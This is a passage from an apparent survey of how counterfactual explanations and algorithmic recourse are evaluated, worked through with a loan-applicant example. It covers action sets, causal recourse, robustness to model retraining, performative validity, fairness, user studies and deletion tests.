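An action a is a list of changes, and the action set A(x) contains every action open to a person with features x. The set can rule out changes to age, let a person gain a doctorate but not lose one, and require the number of credit cards to be a whole number. For a linear model, a standard solver either finds the easiest permitted action or proves that none exists. This took less than a tenth of a second in the experiments.

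Suppose the loan applicant wants approval within a year and by then could earn at most 5,000 pounds more and pay off at most 1,000 pounds of debt. With every change at its limit, the score rises by 0.25 + 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.63, to 1.93, which is too low for approval. The applicant therefore has no recourse within a year. A search that ignored the limits would still return the debt counterfactual, and nobody would learn that the applicant could not make the change in time.

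Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring cost by the largest percentile shift required in any feature. Suppose the extra income would take the applicant from the 30th to the 60th percentile of the bank's customers, the debt repayment from the 50th to the 15th, and the extra years from the 25th to the 45th. The costs are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20, so waiting has the lowest cost, although it was the furthest option by unscaled distance.

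They propose another cost function for lists of suggestions, which assumes that progress gets harder at higher percentiles. The cost depends on how much the share of people above the applicant shrinks. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves that share, for a cost of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while moving from the 50th to the 55th has a cost of only 0.11.

These tools can also score a model by the share of refused people who have any recourse and by the cost of that recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models on data about 30,000 credit card customers, using a penalty that removes features. A heavier penalty hardly affected the error rate, but it left some people without recourse and nearly doubled the median cost for the rest, from 0.20 to 0.39. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Replacing it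 with a record of recent defaults would let people recover from a default.

The results depend on who draws up the action set. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependents as actionable. The suggestions for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This change satisfied every constraint, but no bank would want to recommend it.

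### Knock-on effects

Karimi and colleagues object that action sets still treat features as if each could change alone. In their example, the model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is at $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these reach the threshold. Karimi and colleagues find that, when each change is divided by the feature's range, this raise is about half as large a change as adding $5,000 to the balance.

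To fix this, they search for actions instead of changed inputs. They represent the world as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature's value in terms of the features that affect it, plus a term for unmeasured influences. An action, or intervention, sets some features to new values, and the equations determine what happens to the rest. They then look for the intervention that takes the least effort and leads to approval once all its effects are counted.

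Suppose that each further year in the job also raises the loan applicant's income by 1,000 pounds, or 0.1 units:

income = 0.1 × years in job + u

Karimi and colleagues work out the effect of an intervention in three steps:

1. Abduction: the applicant's current income and years give the remainder, u = 3 − 0.2 = 2.8.
2. Action: the years in the job become 4.
3. Prediction: the income becomes 0.4 + 2.8 = 3.2, and the score is 1.6 − 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0.

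Each year now adds 0.35 to the score, 0.30 directly and 0.05 through income, so the applicant needs to wait 2.0 years instead of 2.33.

The advice can also fail when changing one feature changes another. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends more altitude. The temperature falls by about a degree for every 100 metres, so the predicted yield may not change. They prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the intended input only if none of the changed features affects another feature.

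Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data, for 50 people whom the model had classed as risky customers. Advice based on counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. One 32-year-old would have had to wait six years under this advice, although waiting one year and asking for $800 less would also have worked. Karimi and colleagues had already proved that the best intervention never requires more effort than such advice, so the experiment could only measure the size of the gap, under a cost function and a causal model they chose.

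Causal models also complicate the idea of an immutable feature. Karimi and colleagues separate features that can never change, such as race, from features that can change but not by direct action, such as a credit score. If an employer sets the loan applicant's pay, income is in the second group. A benchmark that listed income as immutable would reject the two-year plan because the applicant's income rises by 2,000 pounds during it.

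The weakness of this approach is the knowledge it requires. If the annual rise turned out to be 500 pounds instead of 1,000, the applicant would score 1.95 after two years, and the bank would refuse again. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) concede in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that causal models are rarely available in practice. If researchers know which features affect which, but not the exact equations, they can estimate an action's average effect on similar people. This estimate is less accurate for any one person and still depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affects several features at once.

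### Assumptions about feasibility and cost

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, question how well changes to features correspond to actions a person can take. Karimi and colleagues recount one of the paper's examples, in which getting a better-paid job changes a person's income and length of employment together.

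This would be a serious problem for the loan applicant. The income counterfactual requires the applicant to earn 14,000 pounds more while the time in the job stays the same. If the applicant gets this raise by changing employers, the years in the job drop to zero and the score is 2.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 1.4, which is still a refusal. To get the loan, the applicant would need a new job that pays 26,000 pounds more than the current one. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet handle actions that change several features at once.

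Cost functions rest on a similar assumption. Ustun and colleagues treat a one-percentile shift as equally hard in every feature by default, and suggest that an expert adjust the weights. The percentiles describe other customers, so even an expert could not tell from them that this applicant looks after a parent and cannot work longer hours.

One option is to ask applicants what they can change. Suffian and colleagues let users choose which features may change and within what range, and their method searches only within those limits, changing up to three features at a time. It decides which features to change together using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one feature from another, so that it doesn't treat features as independent. On five datasets, it did better than DiCE and the method of Ustun and colleagues on proximity, sparsity and feasibility.

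However, Suffian and colleagues simulated the user feedback. Their method also has an advantage on any score that checks whether counterfactuals stay within the limits it used in its search, which is the same problem as with plausibility. Stated preferences address only part of the objection, because an applicant can tell the bank that 14,000 pounds more is out of reach but may not realise that changing employers would reset the years in the job.

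In medical advice, a feature that can change may still not describe an action. Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022), in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, generated counterfactuals for patients at high risk of type 2 diabetes. They held age and sex fixed and treated measurements such as blood sugar, blood pressure and triglycerides as controllable. But a patient lowers triglycerides through diet or medicine, and the counterfactual gives only the target level. The method also tends to produce the smallest change that alters the predicted risk class, and the clinicians who reviewed the results considered some changes too small to matter medically.

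### Changes to the model

Advice takes time to follow, and the model may change in the meantime. Suppose the bank retrains its model while the loan applicant is waiting, and the threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.1. After two years the applicant has a score of exactly 2.0, and the bank refuses the loan again.

The ordinary counterfactual's advice to wait 2.33 years is less accurate, but it would have worked, because the applicant would also have received pay rises during the wait and reached 2.12. The causal method finds the shortest possible wait, which removes this accidental margin. Any method that minimises the effort required tends to leave people at the edge of approval, where a small change in the model can undo their efforts.

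*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that have shown the same fragility with real models. Rawal and colleagues found that recommendations stop working when a model is updated with data from a later period or another place. Others found that retraining on the same data can also make recommendations fail, since two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people.

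Many researchers have responded with methods that search for more robust recommendations. The simplest remedy in the loan example is a safety margin. If the bank advised the applicant to aim for 2.1 from the start, the wait would be 2.29 years, about three and a half months longer. This would protect the applicant from that change in the threshold, but not from a larger one or from a change in the weights.

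The bank could also promise to honour its advice. König and colleagues (2022) cite Barocas and colleagues, among others, for the principle that recommendations should either stay valid indefinitely or carry a clear expiry date. But some actions change the model's output without making the person a better borrower. If the bank guaranteed loans for those actions, it would commit itself to decisions it knew were wrong.

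### Acceptance without improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's output, from improvement, a change in the real condition it predicts. In their example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Getting vaccinated lowers a visitor's risk of infection, whereas taking cough drops hides a symptom and may get the visitor let in without lowering that risk.

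Their method looks for the cheapest action that makes real improvement likely enough:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a) ≥ γ

Y = 1 means the person is actually qualified (or, in the Covid example, not infected), and γ is the required probability. Only changes to causes of Y can satisfy this condition, so the method never recommends treating a symptom. If the model still predicts accurately after people have acted, the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the model's threshold. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this lower bound is 90%.

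They compared this method with ordinary counterfactuals and with the causal method of Karimi and colleagues on four synthetic or partly synthetic datasets. One model predicted programming skill from features such as a degree and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The other two methods recommended only polishing the GitHub profile, and almost nobody who followed that advice became qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience. This took more effort, but it nearly always still led to a favorable prediction after the model was retrained on the same data, while the other methods' advice usually did not.

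### Advice that changes the data

König, Fokkema and colleagues point out that recourse can also undermine itself when many applicants follow the same advice, because they change the data used to train the next model. If a company recommends more activity on GitHub, for example, applicants can install a tool that generates it automatically. The activity then stops indicating skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it.

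The same could happen to the loan applicant. Suppose reliable people tend to stay in their jobs longer, but staying does not itself make people better at repaying loans. If thousands of refused applicants stay in their jobs for two more years on the bank's advice, time in the job becomes a weaker sign of reliability. If retraining the model then lowers the weight on time in the job from 0.3 to 0.2, the applicant who waited two years scores 1.6 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, well short of approval.

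König, Fokkema and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the model is retrained on data from people who followed it. They prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can lose this validity only if it changes a consequence of what the model predicts, or if the model or the advice uses such a consequence to determine who should do what.

Even advice to get a degree can fail in the latter way. In one of their examples, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified, which passes the 50% threshold. The model rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be less able to work independently. If these applicants all earn degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, the share of qualified people among applicants with a degree falls to 43%, and the updated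 model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one all along.

König, Fokkema and colleagues retrained models on data that included people who had followed the advice. With college admissions data, the acceptance rate for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or Karimi and colleagues' method dropped by nearly 80%, while the rate for those who had followed the improvement-focused method did not change. These experiments show how badly advice can fail, but not how often it would, because people's responses were simulated and consequences were deliberately made easier to change than causes.

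### Fairness of recourse

Recourse can be harder for some groups than for others, even if the model treats identical applicants identically. Ustun and colleagues trained two models to predict financial distress, one on a full sample of borrowers and one on a sample that excluded anyone under 35. They set the thresholds so that each model approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. In another dataset, the cost of recourse differed between men and women with similar predicted risks, although the model did not use gender.

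In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) distinguish individual fairness from group fairness. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar counterfactuals. It would be unfair, for example, to tell one applicant to earn 10,000 more and another with comparable finances to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. For groups, they consider equal effectiveness, which compares how successfully members of each group can obtain recourse, and equal choice, which compares how many workable options each group has.

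They build these requirements into the search for counterfactuals, and report that on three datasets this made recourse fairer while preserving proximity and plausibility. The size of the required changes still needs a separate check, because two groups could have the same success rate and the same number of options while one had to change far more, as the young adults did in the experiment by Ustun and colleagues.

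### Whether an explanation has to be actionable

All of these criteria assume that a counterfactual should help someone get a different result in future. But if the true reason for a refusal is something the person cannot change, requiring counterfactuals to be actionable can hide that reason.

A bank might use the same scoring formula but take 0.7 off the score of anyone born abroad. An applicant who earns 30,000 pounds, owes 10,000 pounds and has been in the job for 5 years would score 2.2 and qualify for the loan without the deduction, but scores 1.5 with it. A method that treats country of birth as immutable might report that the applicant needs to owe 6,250 pounds less. This counterfactual is valid and perhaps achievable, but the applicant would never learn from it about the deduction, which is the best ground for a complaint.

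Advocates of recourse largely accept this point. Ustun and colleagues write that the actions they compute do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup treat contesting a decision and obtaining recourse as separate goals. Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, whereas a recommendation has to be faithful to the real-world process the model predicts. König and colleagues suggest showing additional counterfactuals to people who want to object, including ones that change a person's country of origin.

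Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, denies that recourse is essential to an explanation. On this account, people who receive a bad decision are owed evidence that it was fair. That evidence includes a counterfactual about something that was under their control and a demonstration that changing an irrelevant trait, such as gender, would have made no difference. For example, missed payments in the last six months can justify refusing a loan because the borrower could have avoided them. A benchmark that accepts only future actions would discard this explanation, since the borrower can't go back and make the payments on time.

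Leben also argues that a company that has refused someone fairly has no duty to coach them, though doing so would be kind. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, whose work Karimi and colleagues cite, take the opposite view and consider recourse a basis for people's trust and their ability to plan their lives. Leben's argument depends on the refusal having been fair, which is often what the applicant wants to find out. The disagreement is mainly about what institutions owe people, which no benchmark can settle. It still affects how to interpret benchmark results, because a low actionability score is a defect in advice but not necessarily in an explanation of a past decision.

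European law has moved towards counterfactual information without requiring advice. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

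That wording permits a counterfactual explanation but does not always require one. It also concerns what would have happened with different data, whether or not the person could change those data. The bank in the example could therefore follow the Court's suggestion by telling the applicant that someone born in the country would have got the loan.

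## Judging a counterfactual by tests on people

A counterfactual can meet every computed criterion and still mislead someone. Suppose the loan applicant reads that a debt of 1,250 pounds would have secured the loan, and concludes that the bank looks only at debt. The explanation is valid, close and sparse, but the applicant has misunderstood the model. Some researchers therefore argue that because explanations are meant for people, automatic scores need the kind of experimental validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim preferred. For example, closeness is a merit only if people learn more from closer counterfactuals, or at least prefer them.

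Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that few had been tested on people. Of the 117 papers in the survey, 36 reported a user study, and 25 (21%) tested their own method on users. Only seven compared one method with another. Many of the user studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which can show that counterfactuals help but not that a new method's extra constraints do.

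The survey lists five deficits. The table pairs them with the remedies it proposes.

| Deficit | Evidence | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few user studies | 25 papers tested their own method on people | general tests in several domains, and specific tests of each criterion |
| No agreed meaning of plausibility | papers equate it with closeness, suitable features or resemblance to the data, mostly by intuition | find the distance that best matches people's judgements, and report both L1 and L2 until then |
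| No agreed level of sparsity | recommended numbers of changes run from 1 to 30 | report how many counterfactuals change one feature, two features, and so on up to five |
| Coverage rarely reported | 22% of methods report it | report the share of cases with a good counterfactual, and use the local outlier factor to detect bad ones |
| Few comparisons between methods | 40 of the 100 methods, including some compared only with variants of themselves | a shared set of scores |

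The shared set also includes relative distance, which divides the average distance of a method's counterfactuals by the average distance to the nearest real cases with the other outcome. For the loan applicant, the debt counterfactual is 0.875 away by L1 distance and the nearest approved applicant is 2.0 away, so the relative distance is 0.44. Keane and colleagues assume that a value below 1 is an advantage, but say user tests still have to confirm this. They leave actionability out of the set because researchers have not agreed which features in each dataset are actionable.

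In the first direct tests of sparsity, by Maximilian Förster and colleagues, people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with only one, as Keane and colleagues report. Most researchers assume the opposite, that fewer changes make a better explanation. Tests on people matter here because a benchmark that rewards the fewest changes would favour the explanations that these people liked less.

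### Predicting the model and doing a task

Some user studies test whether people can predict what the model will do, some test whether people perform a task better, and others ask people how satisfied they are or how much they trust the system. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured both prediction and opinion. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit, based on units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten. Participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, that John was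 over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group saw only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted another 40 decisions without feedback or explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals significantly improved people's predictions compared with the control group, but only by about four correct answers out of 80. They did not significantly improve predictions compared with causal explanations. People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more, but neither rating differed significantly from the control group's. A study that collected only ratings of the two kinds of explanation would have clearly favored counterfactuals, even though people's predictions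 were almost as good with causal explanations.

The experiment also compared categorical features, such as gender, with continuous ones, such as weight. Participants predicted more accurately when the case depended on a categorical feature, and they improved between the two phases only on those features. The improvement occurred whichever explanation they had seen, so it probably came from practice. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature, since gender had two values in their materials and drinking time had 60.

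Participants in this experiment found categorical features easiest to understand, but common automatic scores either ignore this or work against it. Sparsity ignores the type of feature, while the Gower distance penalises changes of category heavily and so steers a search away from them. Ease of understanding can also conflict with actionability, since participants did best on gender, which most recourse methods would hold fixed.

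A person can also get better at a task without getting better at predicting the model. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI model's help. The researchers compared four conditions: no explanation, feature attributions, ordinary counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one. For the loan applicant, an interval counterfactual might be that any debt up to 1,250 pounds would be low enough.

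When participants could see the model's estimate, those who also saw intervals came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. The ordinary counterfactuals and the attributions produced smaller improvements that were not significant. In the next task, participants saw only the details of a house and had to guess both its price and the model's estimate. No group did significantly better than any other. The intervals seem to have helped people use individual estimates but not learn how the model worked.

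Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are superior to the other explanations. Their results support a weaker claim, because they found no significant differences between the types of explanation, only between intervals and no explanation.

### Closest or plausible

Benchmarks cannot show whether the closest or the most plausible counterfactuals are better for readers. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested which kind helps people learn. In their online game, players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A hidden decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw which choices would have given better results.

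One group of players saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only counterfactuals that appeared in the model's training data. The two groups began alike, but by the last two of the 12 rounds the players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite, because counterfactuals from the training data would show players what typical cases looked like.

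The players' opinions did not reflect this, since both groups found the explanations about equally helpful and usable. The more successful group was also no more accurate at saying which plants mattered. Only the group with plausible counterfactuals identified the relevant plants better than chance, although the difference between the groups was not significant. Players had apparently learned to make better choices without being able to explain them, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the main result.

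The experiment has limits as evidence against plausibility. The plausible counterfactuals were also further from the players' own choices, and these larger changes may have been harder to learn from, whether or not they were typical. The analysis covered 74 of the 100 players, after checks for inattention and careless answers removed 10 from one group and 16 from the other. The players also had no prior knowledge of what a typical alien diet looks like, whereas a loan applicant would notice something odd about a 22-year-old with ten years in the job and might dismiss an explanation that included one.

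### Counterfactuals that people make

Another way to find out what people want from a counterfactual is to ask them to make one. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. The students were told, for example, that the program had mistaken a 5 for a 3, and they edited the image to help the program label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot study with five people used 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

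The researchers ran four counterfactual methods on the same images and compared the results with the students' edits. On the digits, the students made larger changes than three of the methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues. The fourth, Revise, which builds its images with a generative model, made changes about as large as the students' by L2 distance and larger by L1. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the methods that minimise distance.

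When the network misclassified a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods made barely noticeable changes to a few pixels. Delaney and colleagues also compared the images with prototypes, highly typical examples of the intended class, and found that the human versions were closer to them than any method's. The network also had higher confidence in the human versions, with an average confidence in the intended digit of 0.94 for the students' images and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the methods'.

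Part of this typicality may come from the analysis, which averaged all the participants' drawings of each image and compared the average with the methods' output. An average of 42 attempts at a 5 may look more like a standard 5 than most of the attempts do. But averaging can't explain the larger changes, because an average drawing is never further from the original than the separate drawings are on average.

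Two differences might explain why these results seem to contradict those from the alien game, where the closest counterfactuals worked best. The students already knew what a 5 looks like, while the players could draw only on their own previous choices. The students were also producing counterfactuals, while the players were learning from them, and people may well produce large, typical changes yet learn more from small ones.

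It is also unclear whether human counterfactuals should set the standard for automatic ones. The students had no access to the network, so they drew what a 5 looks like to a person. If changing a few pixels makes the network classify a mushroom as a helicopter, that is a fact about the network, and possibly an alarming one. Someone looking for faults in the model needs to know it, and a counterfactual with neatly drawn rotor blades would hide it.

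### What satisfies people

The largest set of ratings for counterfactuals is CounterEval, which Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, created partly to train language models to imitate human raters. On average, the 206 participants spent 42 minutes rating 30 counterfactual scenarios. Most of the eight scales ran from 1 to 6:

- satisfaction: the scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome;
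- feasibility: the suggested actions are practical and realistic;
- consistency: the parts of the explanation do not contradict each other;
- completeness: the explanation is sufficient;
- trust: the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome;
- understandability: the wording is easy to follow;
- fairness: the explanation is unbiased and does not use sensitive features;
- complexity: the level of detail is right, on a scale from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex).

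The scenarios came from the output of counterfactual methods on standard datasets, and the researchers altered some to include bad explanations as well as good ones. Some recommended a change of age or a lower level of education, for example. Average satisfaction per scenario ranged from 1.4 to 5.2.

Almost all the scales correlated with one another, which suggests that people form a general impression of an explanation that influences every rating. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) examines which qualities matter most by predicting satisfaction from the other seven ratings. With ten participants excluded for failing several quality checks, a linear model accounted for 76% of the variance in satisfaction. One extra point of feasibility or trust was associated with about 0.36 points more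 satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness and less than 0.1 for each of the others. Without feasibility and trust, the model accounted for 58%.

This supports the researchers who put actionability first, because people were dissatisfied with advice they thought nobody could follow. Once feasibility and trust were equal, people preferred explanations that seemed more complete, which helps explain why the raters in Förster's studies put a low value on single changes.

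The importance of trust is less informative than it seems, because the trust and satisfaction scales measure nearly the same thing. Someone who doubts that a change would bring about the outcome is unlikely to agree that the scenario effectively explains how to reach it. Each person also gave all eight ratings for a scenario at one sitting, so a general impression of the scenario could make each rating a good predictor of the others. Fairness had almost no separate effect, but every scenario that scored low on fairness also scored low on satisfaction, so other scales may already account for its influence.

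Ratings also seemed to depend on the raters' backgrounds. When Domnich and colleagues grouped participants by rating pattern, the groups differed in medical background and machine learning experience, but not significantly in age or education. Averaging ratings from the general public may therefore be a poor way to learn what doctors want from an explanation.

### Comparing ratings with automatic scores

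CounterEval relates people's ratings to other ratings by the same people, so it cannot show whether a computer could have predicted them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They trained models on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with a method that guides the search towards typical cases of the desired class.

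From the valid results, they chose 85 counterfactuals with a wide spread of automatic scores: 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease. Each of the 167 participants saw 12 of them, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants said whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. As in CounterEval, the five answers tended to be correlated, and the researchers averaged them into a single quality rating.

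They compared the ratings with seven automatic scores. The last column of the table gives the main correlations they report within each dataset.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | number of features changed | negative for mushrooms |
| Proximity | L1 distance from the original | negative for mushrooms |
| Closeness | average distance to the five nearest training records | negative for mushrooms |
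| Diversity | how independent the changed features are of one another | negative for mushrooms, positive for obesity |
| Oracle score | whether a second model agrees on the new class | none highlighted |
| Trust score | how much closer the changed input is to its new class than to any other | positive for obesity |
| Completeness | how much of the five largest SHAP values falls on the changed features | positive for obesity |

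Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall quality rating. This score is a ratio of distances, not a rating of trust given by people. Its correlation with quality was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. The correlations for the other six scores were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

Some correlations were much stronger within individual datasets. For mushrooms they ranged from −0.38 to −0.64, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity they ranged from 0.37 to 0.52, which suggests a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, no score correlated significantly with any rating. The weak overall correlations therefore do not mean that the scores are irrelevant in every dataset. Diversity, for example, had opposite effects for mushrooms and obesity, which would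 partly cancel out when the datasets are combined.

The direction of these effects is uncertain because Liedeker and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations. On their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so a lower number was a better rating. Their conclusions about direction are correct only if they reversed the ratings. If they did not, people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms, and a higher trust score went with lower perceived quality. The correlations would be equally strong either way, so the scores would still be weak and inconsistent guides to people's ratings.

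To test whether combining scores would work where single scores fail, Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven with five types of prediction model. They measured success on held-out explanations with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. The average R² was negative for every type of model they report, from −0.47 for random forests to −1.87 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three scores and reached an R² of 0.33, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

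These failures are less conclusive than they seem, because 25 or 30 explanations are very few for training a model with up to seven inputs. Flexible models can fit the noise in so little data, and a larger sample might reveal a relationship. The correlations within each dataset also suffer from the small sample, since the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or stronger. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a score would need a strong correlation to replace human judgement, and that correlations below 0.3 have little practical use. That is a reasonable answer for anyone who wants to drop user studies, but less convincing for a researcher who wants to know whether a score carries any useful information.

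The study's conclusions are also limited because it used only one method. Benchmarks use automatic scores to compare methods, and counterfactuals can differ far more between methods than within one. A score that is useless for ranking one method's explanations could still help identify a method that people would find much worse. All 85 counterfactuals were valid, so the study could not test how people react to invalid ones.

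The raters were members of the public, whose judgements of a heart disease explanation may differ from a cardiologist's. None of the seven scores measured actionability, although feasibility was among the strongest predictors of satisfaction in CounterEval. Actionability would make little sense for the mushrooms, since nobody can change how a mushroom smells. Liedeker and colleagues leave testing actionability to future work. Until someone tests it, their results are evidence against the scores that benchmarks usually report, but not against automatic scoring in general.

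### Persuasive explanations that are wrong

A weak correlation between ratings and scores is a problem for the scores only if the ratings are a good standard. Suppose the bank told the loan applicant that earning 5,000 pounds more would have been enough. Most people would probably rate this higher than the true figure of 14,000 pounds because it sounds more feasible. But the extra 5,000 pounds would raise the applicant's score only from 1.3 to 1.55, and the bank would still refuse the loan. Participants in a rating study would have no way to know this. Even the trust scale in CounterEval records only whether people believe the changes would work.

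Experiments suggest that this risk is real. Warren and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. People who saw rule-based contrastive explanations felt that they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Keane and colleagues cite other researchers who found that explanations can mislead people into trusting a model by leaving out sensitive features such as race and gender.

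Asking people to predict the model's decisions avoids much of this problem. An applicant who believed the false explanation would wrongly expect the bank to approve someone who earned 35,000 pounds and was otherwise identical. The test works only if it includes cases like this one and people make their predictions without the explanation in front of them, as they did in the second phase of the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

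Task performance also guards against persuasive but false counterfactuals when the result depends on what the model really does. In the alien game, such a counterfactual would have led players to choose the wrong plants, and their packs would have shrunk. The house price task is a weaker test, because participants could get closer to the true price just by copying the model's estimate.

Reliance on a model is a measure of behaviour, but persuasion can raise it just as it raises ratings. In the last part of Röber and colleagues' experiment, participants chose between letting the model estimate a price and doing it themselves. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation, at least when they had all the details of the house. This was mostly sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. With a worse model, the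 same increase would have been a sign of harm. A study of reliance should therefore include cases in which the model is wrong and count how often people overrule it.

Ratings remain useful for questions that only the user can answer, such as whether the wording is clear or the advice seems realistic. An applicant who finds the advice absurd will not follow it, even if it is accurate. But for recourse, the most direct test would be to track refused applicants until they apply again, and none of these experiments did that.

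## The case for separate criteria, and why reviews leave counterfactual methods out

Validity, proximity and actionability are properties of a changed input, which an attribution does not contain. Researchers therefore test attributions differently, and some argue that counterfactuals and attributions need separate criteria. Whether they are right depends partly on how attribution tests work and whether those tests can be used to evaluate counterfactuals fairly.

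### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the tester replaces the input's features with neutral values one at a time, starting with the feature that has the largest attribution, and records the model's output after each replacement. If the attribution has correctly identified the features that most affect the output, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts from an input of only neutral values and restores the original features in the same order, and the output should quickly return to its original value. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests for images and scored each by the area under its curve of outputs.

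In the loan example, the average applicant's values are the natural replacements, because the attributions measure the gap from the average applicant. The attributions were −0.9 for years in the job, −0.5 for income and 0 for debt, so deletion replaces years in the job first. The table compares the resulting scores with those for the reverse order.

| Order of replacement | Start | After one | After two | After three |
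|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, income, debt | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Debt, income, years | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Only the years reverse the decision when replaced alone. With straight lines joining the points, the curve for the attribution's order averages 1.0 above the starting score. The reverse order averages 0.4 above it, and the mean over all six orders is 0.7.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that, for 30 series of sales data, masking parts of a series in order of attribution damaged the forecasts much faster than masking them in random order. This is evidence that the attributions contain some information about the model, but a random order is easy to beat. In the loan example, replacing the income first and the years second would average 0.87, which also beats the random orders, even though it ranks the two main features in the wrong order.

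Deletion scores the debt counterfactual unfairly. Suppose a tester treats the features a counterfactual changes as the ones it identifies as important. Replacing the applicant's debt with the average debt changes nothing, because both are 10,000 pounds, so the debt counterfactual scores zero. The income counterfactual scores 0.5 and the one with more years in the job scores 0.9, although all three are equally valid. The zero results from the replacement value. If the tester replaced the debt with the 1,250 pounds in the counterfactual, the score would rise to 2.0 and the decision would change, but the test would then only check validity.

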